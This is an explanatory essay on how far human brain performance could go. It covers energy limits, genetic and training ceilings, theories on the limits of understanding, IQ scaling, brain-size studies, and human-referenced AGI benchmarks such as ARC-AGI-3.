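Cannell assumed that sending a bit along a wire takes at least 10^-19 joules per nanometre. The brain has about 10^18 nanometres of axons and dendrites, each carrying about 10 bits a second, so signalling would need at least 1 watt. For synapses, he calculated that multiplying to a precision of b bits takes about 2^(2b) electric charges, or 65,536 for 8 bits. At 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second, that adds 0.1 to 1 watt. A brain that runs on 10 to 20 watts would then have little room for improvement.

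Readers set up a prize for the best technical checks of this argument. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, one winner showed that an ordinary coaxial cable would lose less energy than Cannell's minimum for wires. The example shows that the minimum is not a law of physics, although nobody could wire a brain with such cables. The organiser had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but ended up "much more skeptical" and judged the wire model likely invalid. Cannell's energy figure for synapses also depends heavily on how many bits each synapse is assumed to hold. At the 4.6 bits that researchers estimated for rat synapses, Cannell's formula gives less than a hundredth of that energy.

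Even if Cannell were right about the energy, a brain could still do better by using a better method. One commenter on the award page objected to comparing synaptic operations with a computer's arithmetic operations. A computer that performs a million multiplications a second returns a million products, but a million synaptic operations do not correspond to any fixed amount of useful work. Someone can multiply 47 by 86 by adding up 86 copies of 47, which takes 85 additions, or by long multiplication, which takes four single-digit products and a few additions. The first method would be inefficient even if each addition were as efficient as physics allows.

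Other readers pointed out that John von Neumann achieved far more than most people with a brain that used about the same energy. How much more depends on how achievement is measured, but energy use seems unlikely to explain the difference on any reasonable measure. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports an analysis that found the brain uses only 5% more energy during a demanding task than at rest.

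Cannell's claim was narrower than some of these replies suggest. He argued that the brain's circuits are efficient for tasks that mattered in evolution, especially vision. He granted that the brain is inefficient at tasks like multiplying large numbers, and he left out the methods that people learn, such as those they use to discover new theories. The reply about algorithms therefore does not affect most of his argument, but it does mean that the argument cannot be used to set an upper limit on human achievement.

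### What evolution could reach

Evolution can produce structures that come much closer to Landauer's limit than neurons do. A study Wolpert co-wrote found that ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells, use only about 100 times the minimum energy for the computation they perform. But natural selection favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce, and more computing power is not always worth the extra food it requires.

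Synapses that carry signals from the eye to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, provide direct evidence of this compromise. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes experiments in which the natural current at these synapses transmitted the most information per unit of energy, although larger currents would have transmitted more in total. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size* suggests that whole brains also give up some computing power to save energy and space.

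Neurons could probably do more if energy were plentiful. A 20-watt brain uses about 410 kilocalories a day. Needing another 410 might have endangered a hunter-gatherer in a bad season, but most people today could easily eat that much more. Blood could probably carry away the extra heat, if Cochrane and colleagues are right that cooling leaves a wide margin. They still doubt that genetic engineering could make the brain ten times better, because it would have to improve signal speed, synapses, pulse width and energy supply at once. This is a reasonable argument against a tenfold gain in speed, but it does not rule out smaller gains.

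Evolution also has to build on what already exists. In an interview with Scientific American, the neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compared this to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. Bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have similar basic circuits for vision, smell and navigation, which the article takes as a sign that there may be little left to improve. But this similarity doesn't show how much an animal would gain from having more of these circuits or faster ones.

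Primates fit many more neurons into a brain of a given size without evolving a new kind of neuron. In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, but in primates they stay small and closely packed. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. No one studying only rodents would have guessed that a 1.4-kilogram brain could hold so many, which is a reason for caution about claiming that no brain could be better than the human one. Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit like the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead.

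Scientific American describes two studies from 2009 in which people with more direct communication between brain areas tended to have higher IQs or better working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. The working-memory study had only 29 participants, and neither result proves that more direct communication caused the better performance. If it did, the typical human brain is not at the limit of what evolution can produce, because some people already have better brains.

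## What the best performance of a human brain could mean

Two people with equally good neurons can perform very differently, because performance also depends on how their synapses are set. An estimate of the limit of human performance therefore has to account for what people could learn as well as what their brains are made of.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian worked out a standard of this kind for computers. The traditional ideal in economics and philosophy is perfect rationality, which means always taking the action with the highest expected score, given what the agent knows. No real agent can do this in a complicated environment, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but might take 10^50 times too long and lose on time.

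Russell and Subramanian propose bounded optimality instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environment. In symbols, it is the program p with the highest value of

V(p, M, E)

where M is the machine, E is the environment, and V is the expected score. Time spent thinking counts automatically, since a program that thinks for too long scores badly.

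One of their examples has three rules for choosing an action. The rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 points on average. If the deadline always comes after 10 seconds, the machine should run the slowest rule and earn 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in those 10 seconds, the slowest rule finishes in time only 30% of the time and earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second rule earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no combination of the three does better. The machine's best possible average score falls from 0.7 to 0.25, although only the deadline has changed.

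A brain's neurons and synapses correspond to a computer's hardware, and their settings correspond to its program. A programmer can load any program that fits on the computer, but a brain gets its settings from genes, growth and experience. "The best a human brain could do" can therefore mean at least four things.

| Ceiling | Best performance of | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Anyone so far | Nothing |
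| Training ceiling | Anyone who has ever lived, after ideal training | Experience |
| Genetic ceiling | Anyone with any combination of existing human gene variants, after ideal training | Experience and genes |
| Settings ceiling | Any brain that such genes could build, in its best possible setting | Genes and every synapse |

Each ceiling is at least as high as the one above it in the table, as long as the score, time limit and permitted tools stay the same. This order holds only if the definitions are this broad. If the training ceiling covered only people alive today, for example, a record set by someone now dead might exceed it.

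### How far training can move a record

The psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson showed in the late 1970s how much an ordinary person's memory can improve with practice. Their subject, S.F., was Steve Faloon, whom Ericsson describes in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as a very typical undergraduate. The researchers read him random digits, one per second, and he repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got them all right and one digit shorter if he made a mistake.

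A man who practised memorizing digits could at first remember about 7, which is normal. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) reports that he reached 38 after about six months and 70 after eighteen. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reports that he reached 79 after more than 230 hours of practice and that, on other digit tests, he matched memory experts with lifelong training.

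S.F. was a good long-distance runner, and on the fifth day he began to turn groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he used ages and dates for groups that did not work as times, so 893 became 89.3 years, a very old man. This method alone could have taken him to about 28 digits, or seven groups of four. To remember more, he decided in advance how to combine the groups into larger ones, which let him recall them in the right order. His progress stalled twice and resumed each time he added a level of grouping.

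Chase and Ericsson taught the system to another runner, who improved faster than S.F. had. According to *Neural Evidence of Superior Memory*, both students eventually passed 80 digits. A third person invented her own code, based on dates and times of day, but never arranged the groups in advance. She stopped improving at about 18 digits.

The practice does not seem to have given S.F. a larger short-term memory. When the experimenters switched from digits to letters after three months, his span fell to about six. *Can short-term memory be trained?* finds little evidence in later research that extensive practice changes the basic capacity for remembering words and numbers. *Memory behavior requires knowledge structures, not memory stores* argues instead that the result should have led psychologists to abandon the idea of a fixed short-term store. On either view, S.F. improved by using what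 he already knew. Learning must have changed some of his synapses, but there is no reason to think it gave him more of them or made them more precise.

He did not take in information faster either. A random digit carries log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so at one digit per second he received 3.3 bits per second both on the first day and two years later. This is well below the 10 bits per second that people manage in other tasks. But the amount he could keep rose from 23 bits to 262. Chao Lu, who set a world record by reciting 67,890 decimals of pi, kept about 225,000 bits. *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span* reports that his digit span was normal too.

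*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* concludes that with a suitable system there is "seemingly no limit to memory performance with practice". That may be nearly true of digits, but S.F.'s skill did not carry over to letters. Ericsson and Charness (1994) argue more broadly in *Expert Performance* that experts in many fields owe their performance mainly to acquired skills, which can bypass basic limits on working memory. They note that elite performers typically start very young and practise hard every day for more than a decade.

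It is doubtful that training alone could have brought anyone to any record. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Stephen Hsu, 2014) cites a long-running study of children in the top 1% for ability. Those who did best on a mathematics test at about age 13 were the most likely to earn doctorates and patents later. The children did not all get the same training after the test, so the study cannot separate talent from opportunity. For most skills, nobody knows what ideal training would be, so nobody knows how far it could raise performance above the current record.

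### What a different genome could add

Hsu argues that the genetic ceiling on cognitive ability is far above the level of anyone who has ever lived. He estimates that roughly 10,000 gene variants affect this ability, each by a tiny amount. A simplified version of his model shows how he derives the ceiling from these variants.

1. At each of 10,000 places in the genome, a person has a 10% chance of carrying an unfavourable variant. All of these variants lower ability by the same amount.
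2. The average person carries 1,000 of them. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30.
3. Having 30 fewer than average therefore raises ability by one standard deviation.
4. A person with none would be 1,000/30, or about 33 standard deviations above average.

Hsu's own figure is about 100 standard deviations, but his formula leaves out how common the variants are. Including the frequency he gives, 10 to 20%, lowers the figure to between 33 and 50 standard deviations. Even 33 is far beyond John von Neumann, whom he places at perhaps 6 standard deviations above average. In this model, the chance that a person inherits no unfavourable variants is 0.9^10,000, or about one in 10^458, so it would not be surprising if no such person had ever been born.

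The figure of 10,000 variants is uncertain. Hsu compared the genomes of several thousand people and found that a difference of one standard deviation corresponded to about 40 variants, but the random error was 50 to 100.

A bigger problem is the assumption that the effects of genes add up. Hsu gives several reasons for this assumption. Relatives resemble one another roughly in proportion to the genes they share. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so natural selection works mainly on variants that help on their own. And if unfavourable variants are rare, a person will seldom carry both variants in any given interacting pair.

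These are good reasons to expect simple addition to describe the differences between existing people. But nearly all existing people are within 4 or 5 standard deviations of the average, and a rule that works over that range may fail long before 33. Similarly, someone who tested a spring only with small weights would find that it stretches in proportion to the load, but wouldn't learn what load would break it.

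Hsu's best evidence comes from breeding, which has taken plants and animals well outside their original range. After more than 100 generations of selection for oil content in maize, the high-oil and low-oil strains differed by 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day. But a hen needs about a day to form an egg, so further favourable variants can hardly raise the rate unless they speed up that process. Brains have limits too, including the speed of axons and the noise in ion channels. Some combination of existing variants would probably produce a more capable person than any so far, but 33 standard deviations is not a credible forecast, and no one could translate it into a score on a particular task.

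### Settings that no life could produce

The settings ceiling allows any combination of synaptic strengths, including combinations that no upbringing would produce. By Zheng and Meister's generous estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the genome and a century of learning together supply about 4 × 10^10 bits. If nothing else shapes a brain, there are at most

2^(4 × 10^10)

ways for it to turn out. With 5 × 10^14 bits of synaptic strengths, it has 2^(5 × 10^14) possible settings. Dividing one number by the other means subtracting the exponents, and 4 × 10^10 is so small beside 5 × 10^14 that the subtraction hardly matters. Genes and learning could therefore select only about one setting in 2^(5 × 10^14). Random events during growth will take brains to other settings, but no teacher or learner can choose which. At 10 bits per second, choosing every synaptic strength would take 1.6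 million years.

The result depends entirely on the rate of intake. The senses gather about 10^9 bits per second, so 5 × 10^14 bits arrive in less than six days. At 10^7 bits per second, the lower estimate for the optic nerve, the same amount takes about 19 months. If all this input could leave its own lasting trace in the synapses, this kind of limit would not exist.

That seems unlikely, since what people see at one moment is mostly predictable from the moment before. Zheng and Meister also say that no one has convincingly proposed how unconscious input could get past the 10-bit limit and shape the brain in detail. But physical skills may add more, so the true number of reachable settings could be much larger than 2^(4 × 10^10), though it is still probably a tiny share of the total.

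A brain that can reach only a tiny share of its possible settings may still be able to reach the best one. A two-bit device that could only copy its input would be limited to one of its four policies, but would still get a perfect score whenever copying was correct. Most settings of a brain are presumably useless, because synapses with random strengths would not produce speech or even coordinated movement. Evolution has favoured genomes that build working brains, so the reachable settings are much better than a random sample. It is unknown whether they include the best setting or come close to it.

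### Skill from very little input

A learner can also become highly skilled with very little information from outside. AlphaZero, a program by Google DeepMind, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. The rules and the learning method have short descriptions, but the program became better than any human player and needed megabytes to store what it learned.

Information theory has trouble describing what AlphaZero learned from self-play. By a standard theorem, processing data can never increase the information they contain about their source, and by that measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reject this conclusion in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* and trace the problem to the assumption that the learner has unlimited computing power. Such a learner could work out perfect play from the rules at once, so self-play would teach it nothing,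 but a real learner has to carry out the computation.

They propose a measure called epiplexity for learners with limited time. Consider every program that can predict the data within the time allowed, and add two numbers for each:

(length of the program in bits) + (bits needed to describe the data, given its predictions)

The program with the smallest total is the best model this learner could have. Its length is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the learner can find. The rest of the total measures what still looks random.

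Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a fixed rule determines each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so specifying one takes 8 bits. They applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving as training went on and learned a great deal of structure. All three rules take 8 bits to specify, so the length of the description did not determine how much the models could learn.

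People also learn this way. A mathematician can read a list of axioms in a few minutes and spend decades working out what follows from them, so the amount of information a person takes in over a lifetime does not limit their skill. It still limits the number of settings their brain can reach, because a calculation's inputs determine its outcome and there cannot be more outcomes than possible inputs. But thinking can bring a brain to a very good setting that no teacher would have known how to describe.

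The order of the material may also matter. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and with enough computing power the models learned more structure that way. If people are similar, ideal training would sometimes present the same facts in a less convenient order, although an experiment on artificial networks is only weak evidence about people.

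### Whether tools remove the limit

With a pencil, S.F. could have recorded as many digits as he liked. The physicist David Deutsch thinks tools do much more than this. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that appears in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is only speed and memory, people can overcome it with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper.

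1. A universal computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with pencil and paper can do the same.
3. Understanding an explanation is a procedure of this kind.
4. So only a shortage of time or memory could put an explanation beyond people, and tools can supply more of both.

According to Fourmilab's review, the book concludes that humans are "universal explainers", who can in principle explain everything by persisting or by building the tools they need.

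One participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that a truly universal machine needs infinite memory, and that no one can wipe a brain and load it with something new. Limits on memory would then restrict which theories people can entertain. Writing things down partly meets this objection, since a computer's memory does not have to be inside its processor. The third premise is harder to defend, because someone can follow the instructions for long division perfectly without knowing why they work. Perhaps people can understand an explanation only by holding enough of it in mind at once to see how the parts fit together, and paper does not increase how much they can hold in mind. Someone also has to think of the explanation, and being able to run any program does not guarantee finding the right one.

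*Is there a ceiling on what our brains can understand?*, from Wait But Why, argues that chimpanzees could not build a particle accelerator even after a million years with the best teachers, and that it would be strange if the last few million years of evolution had removed every such limit from a closely related species. This gives reason to doubt Deutsch's view that humans can understand everything, but does not disprove it. Deutsch can reply that chimpanzees don't write or program, so tools can't extend their minds as they extend human ones. But he has not shown that writing and programming are enough to understand everything.

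### Whether some questions are closed to human minds

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that some answers are out of a mind's reach because of how it forms concepts, regardless of its speed or memory. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to any property it cannot understand for this reason. He suggests that monkeys are closed to the property of being an electron, and he thinks that humans are closed to whatever explains how brains produce consciousness.

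1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness.
2. People could discover this property only by examining their own consciousness or by studying the brain.
3. Examining consciousness does not reveal it, because introspection shows people their experiences but not how these depend on the brain.
4. Studying the brain does not reveal it either, because observation shows only matter arranged in space, and theories based on such observations introduce only more things of that kind.
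5. So human minds are closed to it.

Philosophers who believe the mind is not physical reject the first premise, as do those who deny that consciousness exists. The second premise overlooks that the two methods can be combined, as when researchers record people's brain activity and ask what they are experiencing. McGinn could answer that this finds correlations rather than explanations.

The third premise seems right. McGinn supports it by pointing out that nobody could discover how life arises from matter just by thinking about the concept of life. But the comparison counts against his fourth premise, since biologists have explained a great deal about life by studying matter. Physicists have also introduced concepts, such as the quantum field, that are very unlike anything they observe. McGinn accepts that a mind whose ideas were all copies of its perceptions could never understand atoms,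 and that human minds are not limited in this way. He therefore needs a reason why theorists who worked out atoms from visible objects could not work out consciousness from neurons, and his fourth premise seems to assume that they couldn't.

McGinn also uses bats to argue that people can't have a full theory of how brains produce experiences. Such a theory would explain the bat's experience of echolocation, and he thinks understanding that explanation would require grasping what the experience is like. People can't do this because they have never experienced echolocation. A critic could reply that a theory might explain which brain states produce which experiences without giving anyone those experiences. For example, a person born blind can learn how eyes and brains distinguish red from green.

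In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) accuse McGinn of confusing two kinds of understanding, since people may be able to state a theory correctly without grasping it intuitively. Vlerick and Boudry quote passages from his later work that describe how baffling consciousness is, and argue that bafflement shows only a lack of intuitive grasp. This is a good answer to those passages, but it is less effective against McGinn's 1989 argument, which is about the concepts people can form and not just how puzzled they feel.

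Deutsch's reply to Rees applies only if the obstacle is speed or memory, so it does not refute McGinn either. But McGinn's case for a different kind of obstacle depends on his fourth premise, which is weak.

### A proof that no one could read

A theorem about whole numbers is a useful test of both views. Three numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest, as in 3² + 4² = 5². Ronald Graham offered $100 for determining whether all the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains all three numbers of a triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that they cannot. Such a division is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included.

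There are more than 10^2355 ways to divide 7,825 numbers into two groups, so no computer could try them all. The program split the problem into a million cases and, within each case, ruled out many divisions at once. This took about two days on 800 processors. The proof fills almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes after compression. At 10 bits per second, a person would need about 350,000 years to take in the compressed version. Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte file from which a computer can rebuild the proof, and a person would need 1,700 years to take that in.

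People can still have good grounds for believing the theorem. The program that translated the problem into logic is only 19 lines long, so a person can check it by hand. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how researchers recreated the proof and checked all million cases with a program they had formally proved correct. This took 2,608 days of processor time, but the checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory. Deutsch is right to the extent that a small machine can get through an enormous argument if it has enough time and somewhere to store the rest.

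We know that the theorem is true, but only part of the reason is easy to follow. In every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, while 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², adding 7,825 to either group completes a triple. But the reason those four numbers must always be divided that way is hidden in a proof that Heule and colleagues call "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

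They do not know whether a proof that people could read exists. If someone finds one, the case will support Deutsch, since people will have found an explanation after using a tool to establish the fact. If every proof is enormous, he could say that there is no deeper explanation to miss. But people would then be able to establish a truth whose proof they could never follow from beginning to end, even with faster computers.

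The only obstacle is the length of the proof. The theorem uses only whole numbers, squares and two groups, all of which a schoolchild can understand, so McGinn's kind of closure is not involved. An argument can therefore be too much for a human mind even when every concept in it is familiar. Rees raised this possibility, and Deutsch thought pencil and paper had dealt with it.

The example also shows how much a human ceiling depends on the permitted tools. A person with a cluster of 800 processors can find out in two days whether the numbers up to 7,825 can be divided. A person with only pencil and paper would probably not manage it in a lifetime, unless a much shorter proof exists. But the cluster has so far been of little help in explaining the answer to someone else.

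## IQ and other measures that use people as the yardstick

All four kinds of ceiling depend on a score. IQ, the best-known score for intelligence, ranks a person among other people, so it cannot measure how much any brain could do. Brain science therefore could not establish a limit such as "no human brain could have an IQ above 250".

### What an IQ score is

IQ test publishers give each test to a sample of people, rank the results within each age group, and convert each rank to a score on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than half of their age group scores 100, someone who does better than 84% scores 115, and someone who does better than 97.7% scores 130.

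No rank is higher than first. The top person among eight billion would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, so their IQ would be

100 + 15 × 6.3 ≈ 195

An IQ of 300 would be 13.3 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one person in 10^40 would score that high. The number therefore doesn't refer to any performance anyone has measured. If the world's population doubled, the highest IQ would rise by 1.6 points even though nobody had become more able. If everyone became much better at reasoning, test publishers would eventually reset the average to 100. They had to do this repeatedly in the 20th century, when scores in many countries rose by about 3 points a decade.

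Some reported IQs above 200 come from an older method, which divided a child's "mental age" by their actual age and multiplied by 100. A four-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old would have scored 300. Such a score shows that a child is far ahead of their age group, but it doesn't show ability beyond the adult range. The method makes little sense for adults because their results don't keep rising with age.

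Real tests stop well short of 195. The Wechsler scale, a widely used test for adults, has a top score of 160. On a bell curve, about one person in 32,000 is above that level, or about 250,000 people worldwide. The test could not rank them, since no test can separate people who get every question right. Harder questions would help, but publishers would also need to test far more people to find out how rare each result is. In a sample of 2,000, the top person's rank corresponds to an IQ of about 149, so higher scores depend on extrapolation.

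We also don't know whether equal steps in IQ are equal steps in ability. Suppose a country's median income is $40,000, 84% of people earn less than $80,000, and 97.7% earn less than $160,000. Converting these incomes to the IQ scale by percentile gives 100, 115 and 130. Both steps are 15 points, but the second represents twice as many dollars as the first. We can't make the same check for IQ because intelligence has no agreed unit.

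Far from the average, IQ scores stop being meaningful. In the simplified version of Hsu's genetic model, a person with no unfavourable variants has 33 standard deviations fewer of them than average, which would correspond to an IQ of 600. But the chance of inheriting none is about one in 10^458, and a rank that rare is 46 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of about 790. The two methods agree closely for ordinary people but differ by 190 points here, and neither score describes what such a person could do.

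### Brain size and test scores

Within the range that IQ tests cover, researchers can check whether people with bigger brains score higher. They measure this with the correlation coefficient r, which is 0 if brain size and IQ are unrelated and 1 if they rise together in a perfectly straight line. The square of r is the share of the variation in scores that brain size statistically accounts for.

Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018) recount in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* that the first study to use brain scans found a correlation of 0.51 between brain size and IQ in 40 college students, and that estimates fell as samples grew. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig's group combined 120 samples with 6,778 people and found a correlation of 0.24. The group found 0.24 again in its update, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), which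 covers 194 samples and more than 26,000 people. The group also tried many reasonable ways of choosing and combining the studies. Most gave values in the mid-0.20s, and the full range was 0.10 to 0.37.

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score 0.24 × 15, or 3.6 points, higher on average. Brain volume is little help in predicting one person's score. Someone who guessed 100 for everybody would typically be wrong by 15 points, and knowing each person's brain volume would reduce that error only to 14.6.

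In an unusually careful study, Nave and colleagues announced their analysis in advance, tested 13,608 British adults, and controlled for sex, age, height and socioeconomic status. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), brain volume explained only 2.1% of the variation in scores on a test of logic and reasoning, a correlation of about 0.14. Men's brains were larger on average, but men did not score higher.

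Other researchers think such figures are too low because short or narrow tests measure intelligence poorly. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* cites a reanalysis that found a correlation of 0.31 in healthy adults and up to 0.39 with better tests. Their objection is reasonable, although Pietschnig and colleagues found signs that selective publication had inflated the results somewhat. Even a correlation of 0.39 would leave 85% of the variation unexplained.

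Brain volume is therefore a poor guide to which of two healthy adults will score higher. These studies also can't show what a much larger brain could do, because healthy adults' brains are too similar in size. One standard deviation of brain volume is roughly 10% of the average. If every additional tenth of the average volume adds 3.6 points, a brain ten times the normal size gains 324 points. If each 10% increase over the previous size adds 3.6 points instead, reaching ten times the normal size takes about 24 increases and adds only 87 points. The two rules predict nearly the same scores for ordinary brains, so studies of healthy adults could hardly distinguish between them.

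The narrow range also means a weak correlation doesn't show that neurons and synapses are unimportant. Height might predict little about success among professional basketball players, who are nearly all tall, but it would matter a great deal if the league included people of every height.

### Elephants and whales

Brain size varies more across animal species than among healthy humans. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* points out that a cow's brain is well over 100 times the size of a mouse's, yet the cow is no smarter. Much of a large animal's brain serves its larger body, which has more skin to monitor and more muscle to control.

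Neuron counts fail in a similar way. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human's. However, 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. One possible reason is the trunk, which contains about 90,000 bundles of muscle, according to *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants*. The elephant's cortex had only about 5.6 billion neurons, roughly a third as many as a human's.

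This suggests counting cortical neurons instead. Suzana Herculano-Houzel had predicted that animals with larger brains than ours would have fewer cortical neurons, so the elephant result is stronger evidence than if she had explained it afterwards. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that the number of cortical neurons, together with the speed of their signals, has "the only tight correlation with intelligence" across species.

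Some whales may have more cortical neurons than humans. *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage"?* (2026) lists published counts of 37 billion for the long-finned pilot whale and 43 billion for the orca, compared with about 16 billion for humans. These figures may be far too high. For the minke whale, counting in thin slices gave 12.8 billion, while dissolving the tissue, the method behind the figure of 86 billion for the whole human brain, gave 3.2 billion. The slice study sampled 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 sections and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. The newer method's results also rest on small samples, with the minke count coming from one whale and the elephant count from half of one brain.

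If the orca count is right, either cortical neurons are not enough for human-level intelligence or orcas are more intelligent than people realise. Deciding between these possibilities would take a test fair to both species, and none exists. Roth and Ursula Dicke made only a rough ranking of species by how complex their behaviour is, so even the best correlation between brains and intelligence depends on a judgement about how to score the animals.

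The elephant shows that a total neuron count cannot be used as a measure of intelligence, because neurons in different parts of the brain do different jobs. The same caution applies to the structural capacity of about 10^15 bits, which is also a sum over the whole brain.

### Human performance as full marks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Many definitions use people as the standard but do not rank individuals as IQ does. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities, each worth up to 10% of the total score. The abilities are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall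 together. Evaluators give the AI tasks adapted from human tests, such as remembering a story or finding the rule behind a pattern.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
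| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are old, so the figure of 57% should not be quoted as the level of current AI. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) used the 2025 results.

A score of 100% is a standard to reach, not a maximum. GPT-5 already had the full 10% available for mathematics, which covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, it would still get the same 10% for mathematics, as would a Fields medallist. Hendrycks and colleagues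 reserve 100% for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, so a typical adult would score lower. They explicitly say that 100% does not represent the combined ability of all educated people.

Critics have mostly objected to how the total score is calculated. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a plain average lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this, writing that an AI with a score of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

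The choice of average can greatly change a system's total score. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the total zero, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0%. But ten full marks give 100% under either average, whatever the weights, so what a system must do to score 100% depends only on how hard the tasks are. Hendrycks and colleagues set them at a human level.

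### Doing better than full marks

*ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026, shows what happens when a system passes the human standard. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. *VISTA* (2026) gives the score for each completed level as

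the smaller of 1.15 and (h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. An AI that needs twice as many actions as people gets 0.25. One that needs half as many would get 4, but the limit reduces this to 1.15. A second limit stops the score for a whole game from exceeding 100%, so very efficient play on one level can only make up for slower play on others.

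The best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra later scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, but at most 62.7% with the standard software. In a run that scored 98.6%, it used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Because the maximum score is 100%, a system that needed only a quarter as many actions as the human baseline could score at most 1.4 points higher.

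The baseline isn't a human ceiling either. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and many must have done better than the median. A ceiling for these games would be the lowest average number of actions that any first-time player could achieve. No one has calculated it, and it would depend on which games were likely to come up.

Some definitions set a higher standard. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd describes a Google DeepMind scale that compares AI with people skilled at each task. "Competent" AGI beats half of them, "expert" AGI beats 90%, and AGI at the top level beats every human. The top level therefore depends on the best human performance so far, which a more talented or better-trained person may surpass.

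### Why people still use them

The best argument for human-referenced measures is that anyone can check them. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so no one could settle whether they were right. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their tasks clearly enough for others to grade an AI and compare results.

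*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates this kind of definition highly because it draws on a century of work on human tests and names a precise comparison group. The one ambiguity the paper finds is whether an AI passes if it performs well only when someone prompts it. AGI Society warns more broadly that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

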